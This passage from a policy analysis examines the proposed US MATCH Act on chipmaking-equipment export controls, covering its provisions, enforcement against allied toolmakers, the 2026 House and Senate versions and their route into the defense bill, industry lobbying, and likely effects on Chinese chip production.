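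The bill's definition covers any kind of product and is broader than today's foreign direct product rules, which apply to goods made with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in December 2024 that each rule covers a specific combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses. The two rules it added that month cover only chipmaking equipment.

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer sells an ordinary water pump to a SMIC fab that makes only older chips. The pump has no American parts, but its controller contains a chip. The December 2024 rules don't cover the pump because it isn't chipmaking equipment. Under the bill, the chip would make the pump an applicable item, and the fab is a covered facility. If Japan were on the list, US regulations would have to prohibit the sale.

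The bill would also make it harder to argue that a chip was made without American technology. At present, BIS treats a chip inside a foreign machine as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. In principle, an exporter could resolve it with good evidence that no American tool was used to make the chip. The bill writes a presumption into its definition, which covers products with chips "presumptively designed or produced, directly or indirectly" with technology, software or equipment under US rules. The bill describes no way to rebut this presumption. Few exporters could produce such evidence anyway, so the practical difference is probably small.

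The largest change for the Netherlands and Japan would be losing their present exemption, which they hold as two of the 33 countries listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. For the most advanced machines, the December 2024 rule also exempts exports from any other country that has adopted equivalent controls. The 33 listed countries don't have to show that their own controls are equivalent, but the bill would require them to do so, and for many more machines.

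### Enforcing the rules against a foreign company

The bill contains no penalties of its own. BIS would presumably issue the new regulations under the 2018 law and use its penalties, which apply to any "person," not only Americans. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section allows fines of up to $1 million for a willful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Courts can also order a convicted company to forfeit the proceeds.

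The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil penalties without a criminal conviction. The maximum per violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. *Penalties*, a BIS guidance page, gives the fixed sum as $374,474 from January 2025. The maximum for illegally selling a $50 million machine would therefore be $100 million.

A large toolmaker could survive a fine like that, but it might not survive a denial order. Such an order bars a company from any transaction involving goods, software or technology under US export rules, and bars everyone else from dealing with the company in those transactions. An order against Cymer's parent would stop Cymer from sending it lasers. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, if it believes a violation is about to happen or is continuing.

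Washington would find it hard to use this power against ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. ASML supplies the fabs that produce chips for American companies, and a denial order would interrupt the fabs' supply of machines and parts. ChinaTalk asks whether the United States would cut allied companies off from its technology or seize their assets. A fine, or a denial order limited to certain products, seems more likely. The threat alone could still work, because banks, suppliers and shareholders would press a company not to take the risk.

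BIS would also have difficulty collecting evidence abroad. It can investigate outside the United States only where the applicable law permits, so it would usually need help from the Dutch or Japanese government. It could more easily get evidence from a company's American subsidiaries, whose records it can subpoena.

Servicing by foreigners is the weakest part of the legal case. The 2018 law bars anyone from servicing an item subject to US rules if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. This would cover an engineer who knowingly repaired a smuggled machine. It fits less well when a Chinese citizen working for ASML recalibrates a machine that SMIC bought legally in 2024. BIS could treat the delivery of any replacement part or new software as the violation. If the engineer supplied neither, BIS would have to rely on the bill's instruction to require a license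 for all servicing.

The replacement text from later in April is meant to strengthen this part. Officials would have to consider "clarifying" how the existing ban on servicing applies. BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers about their obligations and the possible penalties, which would make it hard for those companies to claim that they had not known about the rules.

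### The waiver

The head of BIS and the secretary of state could jointly postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defense and energy concurred. They would have to certify to Congress that the delay was in the interest of national security even though China might use it to stockpile machines, and that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward controls "fully aligned with", or stricter than, those the United States would otherwise impose. A report would explain the decision and describe what officials had already done to prevent stockpiling.

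The waiver can only delay the controls, so a president could not use it to exempt a friendly country. Progress by one ally is enough to justify the waiver, but it moves the deadline for every country. If Japan were close to adopting its new rules, the Netherlands would get the same 90 days even if it had not started on its own. On a plain reading, the waiver would also postpone the new rules on American machines, which fall under the same deadline.

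Stockpiling is a serious risk even without a waiver. The bill would give Chinese fabs five months' notice of a ban without freezing sales during that time. At their 2024 rate of 90 immersion machines a year, they would buy about 37 more in 150 days and about 59 in 240, and they would have a strong incentive to order faster. Deliveries would depend mainly on ASML's spare capacity and on whether the Dutch government stepped in early.

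### How controls would end and return

If a listed country later adopted all the required controls, officials could lift or modify the American controls on its exports after notifying Congress. The bill uses the word "may", so a government that complied late would have no guarantee of relief.

The rule for countries that later loosen their controls is stricter. If officials lifted the controls and then determined that the country had materially weakened, suspended or revoked its own, they would have to notify Congress and reimpose the American controls within 60 days of that determination. But the bill sets no deadline for making the determination, so an administration that did not want to act could put it off.

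The clause also leaves a gap for countries that comply on time, because it can restore only controls that the United States has imposed and then lifted. If all the allies complied by day 150, officials certified it, and the Dutch government began approving licenses for immersion machines a year later, no clause would require the United States to respond, because there would be no earlier American control to restore. BIS could still act under its existing powers.

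Annual reports, the first due on day 180, would at least bring such a change to light. Each report would list the covered machines, the covered facilities and the companies that own or run them, and compare American and allied controls. It would also describe the past year's diplomacy and any unilateral American action. Officials would have to certify that every covered export to a country of concern, and every delivery or repair at a covered facility, needed an American or allied license under a policy of denial. They could not honestly certify this if the Dutch were approving sales.

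The whole Act would expire five years after enactment. Companies would remain liable for earlier violations, and BIS could probably keep the regulations under the 2018 law, but it would no longer have to. The House text as introduced would therefore bind the present administration and the next one for most of its term. ChinaTalk's description of the bill as making American chip controls "almost immutable" is too strong for that text.

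### The calendar for a law signed on December 20, 2026

If the president had signed the introduced text on December 20, 2026, its deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Date | Time since enactment | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2026 | Day 0 | Talks with allied governments begin |
| February 18, 2027 | Day 60 | Officials send Congress the list of machines and facilities |
| March 20, 2027 | Day 90 | Officials brief Congress on the talks |
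| May 19, 2027 | Day 150 | New rules on American machines; certificate or list of allied countries |
| June 18, 2027 | Day 180 | First annual report |
| August 17, 2027 | Day 240 | Latest date for the day-150 steps if officials use the full waiver |
| December 20, 2031 | Five years | The Act expires |

The rules on listed countries have no deadline of their own, but the report due on June 18 partly makes up for that. Officials would have to certify by then that covered sales needed a license and would be refused, which they could not do if Dutch machines were still going to China freely. So they would have 30 days after listing a country to write the regulations.

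A waiver would give officials until August 17 to put the controls in place, but they would still have to certify on June 18 that licenses were required everywhere. The waiver does not mention the report, so they would have to submit it without the certification or ask Congress to accept it late.

### How much choice allies would keep

Allies could choose how to stop these exports but would have little say over which ones. Washington would draw up the list of machines, decide which facilities to cover and judge whether an ally's rules were good enough. To stay off the list, Japan would itself have to block the sale of the water pump to SMIC, so the pump's manufacturer would lose the order whether or not Japan acted.

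A government that complied would mainly gain control over how the rules operated. Its own officials would handle the applications, and its companies would answer to domestic courts for most of their sales. The companies would also not have to follow a separate set of American rules for the same machines. This would help a company that needs quick answers about thousands of parts, but it would not replace the lost business.

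Supporters say the pressure is necessary. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a deadline in law turns the use of the foreign direct product rule into a "credible commitment". Allied governments have had little reason to hurry while Washington could keep negotiating. A law that removed this option would change what they expect, but less than supporters suggest, because officials would still decide what counted as the same practical effect and how strictly to enforce the rules. ChinaTalk, discussing whether laser suppliers could keep delivering, expects the administration to do no more than the bare minimum.

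Critics say the bill breaks with how the United States has treated its allies. Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, contrasts the bill with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries agree on common export controls voluntarily and by consensus. Earlier uses of the foreign direct product rule did not cover whole categories of allied equipment regardless of how the buyer would use it. In Suri's view, a toolmaker could try to avoid the bill's controls by removing American technology from its machines, but would find this extremely difficult.

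A government might also prefer to let Washington impose the rules. Beijing could retaliate if the Dutch government banned the sales itself, whereas Dutch ministers could protest an American ban and tell Beijing they had no part in it. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about the White House, which could tell China that Congress had left it no choice. Leaving the ban to Washington would be risky for the Netherlands, because ASML would then face American penalties and the Dutch government would have given up control over the licenses.

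Open resistance has worked before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. Western European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk calls the comparison imperfect because Reagan acted with little consultation, whereas talks on chipmaking equipment have gone on for years. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the bill mostly threatens the profits of particular companies.

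The Netherlands could still order ASML to honor its service contracts in China. ASML would then have to break either Dutch or American law, and it depends on the United States for its lasers and for some of its largest customers.

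## April to October 2026: the committee vote and the move into the defense bill

By mid-June there were four versions of the bill: the House bill as introduced, the Senate bill, a replacement that a House committee took up in April, and a revision of that replacement that Baumgartner drafted for the defense bill. They differed in how long allies would have to match the American rules and how strict those rules would be.

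### Sponsors and cosponsors

Baumgartner introduced his bill in the U.S. House with ten cosponsors, five from each party. The Republicans were Rich McCormick, Bill Huizenga, Jefferson Shreve, Mike Lawler and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP. The Democrats were John Mannion, Jared Golden, Josh Riley, Maggie Goodlander and Suhas Subramanyam.

By June the bill had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Most of the newcomers were therefore Republicans. Those who had joined by late April included Republicans Ryan Zinke, Keith Self and Chris Smith and Democrats Brad Sherman, George Whitesides and Jonathan Jackson (BillTrack50, 2026).

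Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate bill on April 13. His three cosponsors were Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York. Schumer had been a cosponsor for seven months when he called for the bill's passage in November. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

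### The April 22 markup

On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a markup, a session in which a committee amends bills and votes on whether to send them to the full chamber. It took up 22 measures, most of them on export controls. Baumgartner had prepared a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text of a bill. The committee used the substitute as its starting text, so it held no separate vote on adopting it.

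The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists two amendments to the substitute. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered one and withdrew it. Baumgartner offered the other, and the committee adopted it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The summary does not describe either amendment, so the approved text may differ in places from Baumgartner's draft of April 20. The committee then voted 36 to 8 to send the amended bill to the House.

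The summary gives only the totals, not the names or reasons of the eight members who voted no. Two other votes that day help estimate each party's support. A Republican bill on how agencies propose export rules passed 25 to 19, and a Democratic amendment to another bill failed 19 to 25. Both votes probably followed party lines, with 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats present. If the same members voted on the MATCH Act, at least 17 Republicans and 11 Democrats supported it. Only two of the day's 22 measures drew more opposition, and ten passed unanimously.

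The committee approved other bills that would help with the enforcement problems the MATCH Act leaves open, by stationing more export control officers abroad, raising civil penalties and rewarding whistleblowers. It also voted 43 to 0 to have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the existing chip controls on China have worked, though the MATCH Act would extend those controls without waiting for the report.

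Two Republican chairmen described the bill differently that day. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), a press release from House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast, says the bill requires a review of which machines the United States and its allies should control and which Chinese factories do advanced work. *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, from the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, says it bans selling the most essential equipment to any country of concern. The substitute contains both a review and strict controls, but Moolenaar's description fits the introduced bill better than the substitute, which would let officials approve an occasional sale.

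### Deadlines and licenses in the four versions

The fourth version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner drafted in June. It closely follows the committee substitute.

| | House bill as introduced, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | Committee substitute, April 20 | Text for the House defense bill, June 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of machines and factories | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
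| Account to Congress of talks with allies | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 240 |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Policy on applications to export | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal | Presume refusal |
| Incentives for allies | Officials assess them | Congress endorses them and officials assess them | Officials assess any that are needed | Officials assess any that are needed |
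| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

The substitute's shorter waiver does not make up for its later deadline. With the full extension, officials could wait until day 300 to report which allies had complied, compared with day 240 under the introduced text. At their 2024 rate, Chinese fabs would buy about 74 immersion machines in 300 days.

The waiver in the substitute postpones only the decision on allies, whereas the one in the introduced text would also have delayed the rules on American machines. Under the substitute, BIS would have to restrict American machines by day 240 even with a waiver, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could have another 60 days to make sales that American firms could not. But another clause forbids officials to use the waiver in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and an American toolmaker could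 argue that almost any waiver would harm that lead.

The Senate's waiver also leaves the rules on American machines in place. It appears to apply to each country separately, since the officials granting it must certify that "the" ally is taking concrete steps. If so, progress in Japan would not give the Netherlands more time, although it would under the House bill as introduced.

The change from refusing applications to presuming refusal lets officials make exceptions, such as for a part that a fab needs for safety. The substitute is even looser on repairs, because its definition of a countrywide control requires a license for servicing but sets no policy for judging the application. However, officials would have to certify every year that they reviewed servicing applications under the same standard as exports, so they could not easily adopt a more lenient one.

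### The list of machines

The U.S. Senate bill and the House bill as introduced name the same four types of tool, but the House substitute names none of them. The substitute therefore drops the House bill's blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Senate bill as introduced still has the ban.

The substitute relies on BIS classification numbers instead. Its minimum list includes everything in 3B001 and 3B002, the classifications for more tightly controlled production and inspection machines. The list includes only one entry from 3B993, a classification that contains machines also used to make older chips. That entry covers less precise immersion lithography, and the substitute drops one of its technical limits, apparently the one on overlay. Immersion machines such as the NXT:1980i would therefore stay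 under a countrywide control, even though the text no longer names them.

By default, the substitute no longer covers the other machines in 3B993, such as cleaning and annealing tools. Officials would have to decide to add them. Through-silicon-via and cobalt tools would stay on the minimum list only if they fall under an existing control, such as the technical limits in 3B001.

The substitute's list is longer in other respects. It includes machines, software and parts that already need a license for any destination in a country of concern, if officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The license requirement can be American or that of an allied supplier country, so stricter Dutch or Japanese rules could add items to the American list. The clause also covers parts for chipmaking machines, which matters to Chinese toolmakers because they still buy foreign components.

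Officials would have to specifically consider several of these components, including electrostatic chucks (which use electric charge to hold a wafer in place), radio frequency generators (which power the gas in an etching machine), and the light sources and optics for lithography. If officials left one off the list, they would have to explain why to Congress and certify that the government had no information suggesting that it belonged there. Most officials would be reluctant to certify that about a laser for an immersion lithography machine.

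The substitute also changed the test for adding other machines. It no longer fixes the comparison with Chinese machines at the date of enactment, which would let officials take account of new Chinese products in their yearly reviews. But it defines advanced-node chips using the BIS definition as of January 1, 2026. If manufacturers found a way around the current thresholds, as they did with DRAM before December 2024, BIS could change its own rules but not the thresholds in the Act.

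The Senate bill keeps the comparison at enactment and makes it much stricter. Chinese production would have to meet 75 percent of demand from all the countries of concern. If fabs in those countries needed 400 etching machines of a given type each year, Chinese firms would have to make 300. Advanced chipmakers outside those countries would also have to consider the machines at least as good as the market leader's, taking account of cost, speed, reliability and precision. A machine could satisfy SMIC and still fail this test because Intel or TSMC would not buy it. Foreign versions would then stay banned, even though China could manage without them.

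### The named companies

The substitute no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, two of the five Chinese companies at the center of the introduced bill. It still covers the other three, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by referring to section 5949, which it now cites correctly, but only if US controls on particular buyers or uses already restricted them on January 1, 2026. The text gives a January 2025 BIS rule as an example of such controls, which suggests that the drafters wanted to include a company that BIS restricts because of the chips it makes, even if it is not on the Entity List. Chinese toolmakers of any size remain covered.

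The change would matter to a Hua Hong fab that makes only 40 nm chips. The bill as introduced would treat the fab as a covered facility and cut off nearly all its foreign supplies, including water pumps. The substitute would not cover it, because it makes no advanced-node chips. The fab still could not buy an immersion machine, but it could buy chemicals, spare parts for less advanced tools and foreign machines that China can match. The 7 nm line planned by Huali, Hua Hong's sister company, would be a covered facility once it went into production. Before then, suppliers could argue that it was not yet "engaged in the production" of advanced chips.

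The substitute also removes the clause on business partners. The Senate bill keeps that clause and names Huawei and Hua Hong. It covers sites under common ownership or control with the companies but, unlike the introduced House text, not every site they have ever owned.

The Senate bill would give foreign-owned fabs somewhat more protection. Under it, making advanced chips would make a fab a covered facility only if the company that owns or operates it is from a country of concern or has its ultimate parent there. A new TSMC fab in China would therefore not be covered on that basis, but it would be under either House text. The countrywide control on machines would still apply to it, because all three texts exempt only fabs that exist when the bill becomes law.

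### Diplomacy, American toolmakers and the expiry date

None of the versions offers allies money, market access or relief from other American trade measures. The Senate bill comes closest. Its opening statement says a diplomatic agreement, including one reached through "positive incentives", is the best and most lasting way to align the rules. That statement has no legal force, and the bill would only require officials to describe and assess possible incentives. The substitute calls for much the same assessment but doesn't endorse a diplomatic agreement as the best approach.

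The Senate bill gives allies more protection at the deadline than the House versions do. To trigger American controls on a country's machines, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government could decline to certify this, although it would then miss a deadline in the law. Under the House versions, officials would only have to put the country on a list.

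The substitute adds a safeguard for American companies, and the June text keeps it. Under it, nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt unilateral controls if an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. The clause may merely confirm the bill's purpose, which is that the United States must extend its rules to an ally's machines if the ally fails to act, so that everyone faces the same restrictions. But a reluctant administration could also cite it as a reason to delay the rules on American machines until it had settled the matter with every ally. The text does not settle which reading is right, but the first is more convincing because the bill's other provisions plainly require rules on American machines by day 240.

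The Senate bill has a different safeguard, which preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports. This would make it hard to argue that the bill replaced stricter rules or prevented BIS from adopting them.

The substitute also tightens the rule on allies that go back on their commitments. Officials could decide from a country's handling of license applications that it had weakened its controls, even if its written rules had not changed. This would help if the Dutch government kept immersion machines on its control list and then approved most sales. But the substitute leaves open the gap for countries that comply on time and loosen their practice later.

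Both later House texts kept the five-year expiry, but the Senate bill has none. ChinaTalk's mid-2026 description of the controls as "almost immutable" therefore fits the Senate bill better, since a president who wanted to drop a listed machine would need a new act of Congress. Whether the final defense bill includes an expiry matters more than most of the differences in the machine list, because it determines whether the mandate lapses or stays in force if a later Congress does nothing.

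### June and July: the House defense bill

On June 16, the day after the House Armed Services Committee reported its defense bill, H.R. 8800, Baumgartner had an amendment ready that would add the MATCH Act to the bill.

The new draft corrected the careless wording of the certificate on allied controls, which now applies only to goods going to a covered facility. It also requires officials to consult allies as they draw up the list of machines and factories, and drops the requirement that the secretaries of state, defense and energy agree to a waiver.

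The House text also adds a confidentiality clause. Officials could send Congress the certificate on allied compliance, the case for a waiver and the annual reports in confidence, and the committees would have to keep them private. This could help an ally cooperate without provoking Beijing, but people outside those committees would find it harder to check whether an administration had accepted weak Dutch or Japanese rules as equivalent.

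The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor, so a drafted amendment may never get a vote. The House then has to approve the committee's terms for the debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House rejected the first set of terms, 198 to 224, on June 30. It approved a second set, 214 to 211, on July 21.

Those terms allowed 320 amendments. The summary does not identify them, so it does not show whether Baumgartner's was among them or whether the House adopted it. The House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, but that vote alone does not show that the full House approved the MATCH Act. The April committee vote is better evidence of support for the act.

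Under the terms of debate, the House also had to attach an unrelated bill, the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, to the version it sent to the Senate. The Armed Services Committee had approved the defense bill by 44 to 12, a much wider margin than in the full House vote. A chip-control provision in such a bill would depend on negotiators resolving disputes that have nothing to do with chips.

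### July to October: the Senate manager's amendment

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on June 10. The committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party usually manage such a bill on the floor. They collect provisions that both sides can accept, often from bills that belong to other committees, and offer them together as a manager's amendment. One vote can then add dozens of measures to the bill without a separate debate on each.

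Unnamed sources told a reporter in mid-July that the manager's amendment would include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a press item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales of AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had led the effort to include all three bills.

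Inclusion in this package suggested support among senior senators, because an important committee chairman can often keep a measure out by objecting to it. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had endorsed the three bills, welcomed the news. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that the bills would help the government counter legal and illegal attempts to acquire American technology.

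According to the press item, the package would shorten the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on sales of the most advanced AI chips from two years to 18 months. The item gives no such detail for the MATCH Act, so it is unclear whether the managers used the Senate's 150-day deadline or the House's 240-day deadline, and whether they included an expiry date.

The Senate had no chance to adopt the package that month. On July 14 its leaders tried to begin debate on the defense bill, but the vote was 50 to 46 and they needed 60 votes. Democrats blocked the debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Without a debate, no senator could offer an amendment. The majority leader kept open the option of a second vote, but the Senate had taken no further step by July 24, the Congressional Research Service reported.

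By early October, congressional negotiators were nonetheless working on a final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute on October 15, compares the bill the House passed with the one the Senate committee approved. This indicates that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version. The committee's bill presumably lacked the MATCH Act, since the managers had planned to add it on the floor.

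The bill's best route was therefore a package of proposed additions that the Senate had never voted on. This was a weaker position than inclusion in a bill that both chambers had passed, but negotiators can add a provision that neither chamber has voted on to the final defense bill if the leaders and the relevant committees agree. Lobbyists still treated the package as a source for the final text in October, when the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, endorsed the package's language on organized retail crime.

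### Industry lobbying

Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported after the April markup that the White House and companies had already raised concerns about new limits on shipments of chipmaking tools. By July the technology industry had mounted significant opposition to all three bills, according to the item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted, though the lobbying on each was different. The item does not name the companies.

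The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that some of the broader business lobby's attention was on other parts of the defense bill. The letter, sent to the leaders of both armed services committees on October 6, singled out for support provisions on military purchasing, intellectual property, cybersecurity, data centers in orbit, export financing and retail crime, none of which concerns chip controls. Its first requests for changes were to drop a limit on share buybacks by defense contractors and to revise a rule on the government's rights to contractors' technical data. These issues affect far more of the Chamber's members than a ban on selling lithography machines to China.

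American toolmakers would gain from the bill if Tokyo Electron lost the right to sell to Chinese fabs that Applied Materials and Lam cannot supply, but they would lose if the list grew to include machines that they still sell freely to Chinese makers of older chips.

Several changes in the House substitute point in that direction. It drops the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, whose leading makers are Lam and Tokyo Electron, and leaves most of 3B993 off the minimum list. It adds the clause on unilateral controls and forbids any waiver that would put American companies at a disadvantage. It would also let companies give officials information confidentially during the yearly review. These changes don't prove that toolmakers asked for them, because allied governments also had reason to want a narrower list and Baumgartner had reason to seek a text that more of his colleagues could support.

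## Whether the bill would slow Chinese chipmaking

Supporters argue that China cannot replace its foreign immersion lithography machines, that these machines need foreign parts and engineers, and that without those parts and engineers China's output of advanced chips would fall within one to a few years. There is good evidence that China depends on this foreign support, but the estimates of how fast output would fall are closer to informed guesses.

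The shortest estimate, a year, comes from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, which itself doubts that Chinese fabs would come to a halt. FDD Action wrote that the bill could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years" but gave no calculation. McGuire testified in 2025 that China likely could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but later in the same testimony he predicted only that its advanced production would degrade, and he gave no date. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) who support the bill, also relies on unnamed experts, who think China would struggle to keep the machines working. None of the four sources cites failure rates, stocks of spare parts or a comparable case.

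Chinese chipmaking seems more likely to decline slowly than to stop suddenly. TrendForce expects fabs without the equipment makers' support to lose efficiency and yield, the share of chips that work. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the servicing ban matters more than the sales ban because it would turn every ASML machine in China into a depreciating asset.

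### The machines China has and the chips it makes

More than 300 foreign DUV machines are probably running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Chinese chipmakers spent over $13 billion on such machines between 2024 and early 2026.

The figure of 300 probably covers only immersion machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. That number fits McGuire's counts of immersion machines, which leave 50 to 60 for 2023. Purchases before 2021 and after 2024 could bring the total to about 300.

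ASML's China president, Shen Bo, gave a much larger figure in an interview in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). He said ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology (measuring) machines in China by the end of 2023. That total covers deliveries since 1988 and includes many machines that cannot make advanced chips.

China's output of AI chips is still small. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a leading Nvidia AI chip, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a report that Huawei is making 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and estimates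 that this is less than 1 percent of US-designed production after adjusting for quality. Both Feith, a former Trump administration official, and the foundation support the bill.

These volumes suggest that China uses most of its immersion machines for other chips. If servicing stopped, Beijing could protect AI chip production by stripping machines in other fabs for parts. Engineers reportedly did something similar for China's prototype EUV machine, using components from older ASML machines. Production of chips for cars and appliances might therefore fall first.

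Memory chip production could also fall early. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt cutoff would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML. Memory is already in short supply worldwide, so buyers outside China would also pay more.

### Who would repair the machines

Tokyo Electron, like ASML, hires its field engineers in China, according to ChinaTalk. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the foreign firms left, fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. Shen expected ASML to have more than 1,600 employees in China by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018, though many of them do work other than field engineering.

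The engineers would still lack some of the support they have now. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands for certain jobs, and TrendForce doubts that outside repair firms could fully replace the makers' precision parts, proprietary software and process settings. Chinese fabs have already used third-party engineers and gray-market parts (sold without the maker's approval) to rebuild older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

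The closest precedent for the bill is October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from advanced Chinese fabs. Three years later, McGuire told Congress that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, was still operating despite losing all access to US technology. He said such fabs had even expanded and improved their yields. He credits allied machines and maintenance, and Tokyo Electron could replace some American tools. But the case shows that a fab can survive the loss of several major suppliers for years. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML's only competitor in immersion machines is Nikon, which is small.

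### Replacing an excimer laser

The excimer laser in a DUV machine produces pulses of ultraviolet light in a high-pressure gas chamber. Their timing cannot vary by more than a few trillionths of a second. If one of these lasers wore out at SMIC after the bill's controls took effect, SMIC could try to buy a replacement from ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton or a Chinese supplier.

Cymer probably already needs a license to send an American-made laser to SMIC's 7 nm lines, because US rules block American equipment from going to advanced Chinese fabs. The bill would extend this restriction to the rest of SMIC's fabs.

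The bill would change more for Gigaphoton. Its lasers presumably contain chips, so under the House text as introduced, either Japan or the United States would have to stop it from supplying any SMIC fab. Senator Pete Ricketts's office also says the bill would cut off all foreign exports to the five named companies' facilities. Enforcement against a Japanese supplier is less certain.

For a Chinese fab with no ties to those companies or to a Chinese toolmaker, access to the laser would depend on Japan. If Washington listed Japan, U.S. regulations would have to cover immersion machines and their components, so the fab could not buy the laser. If Japan adopted matching controls instead, they would generally cover the laser only if officials found that no Chinese company made a comparable one in high volume.

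ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible replacement supplier but gives no figures for its lasers' power, lifetime or production. A good Chinese laser would help SMIC directly and could also give officials a reason to leave foreign lasers off the countrywide list. Unauthorized vendors sometimes copy leaked designs, so they might supply other parts.

A shortage of chemicals could stop a fab sooner than a worn-out laser would. Fabs use up light-sensitive coating on every wafer, and Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the coatings used with the main types of DUV machine, according to the AI Futures Project. The ban on supplying covered facilities includes chemicals. But officials would have to base US jurisdiction over a Japanese coating on the American technology or equipment used to make it, because the coating contains no chips.

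### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 China came closer to having its own immersion machine. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in 2023 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, The Straits Times, 2026). It has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A day later, DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were testing them (*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026).

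ASML, by comparison, shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28 nm chips in a single exposure and reach 7 nm with repeated exposures, a technique SMIC already uses on its ASML machines. But Aishengna has not disclosed the machine's speed or accuracy. The *Financial Times* compared Yuliangsheng's earlier test machine to an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan, and late parts deliveries have limited its output this year.

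SMEE is further behind on its own. The most advanced machine it sells is for 90 nm chips, and in December 2025 it won a government contract for an even less precise machine. In April, Asia Times quoted Chinese commentators who expected the bill's effects to be short-lived because of SMEE's SSA800, a 28 nm immersion machine. According to Tom's Hardware, no fab has deployed it.

Forecasts of when China will have a real substitute vary widely. Analysts at the bank UBS expect it to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers and judged that China was about where ASML stood in 2004.

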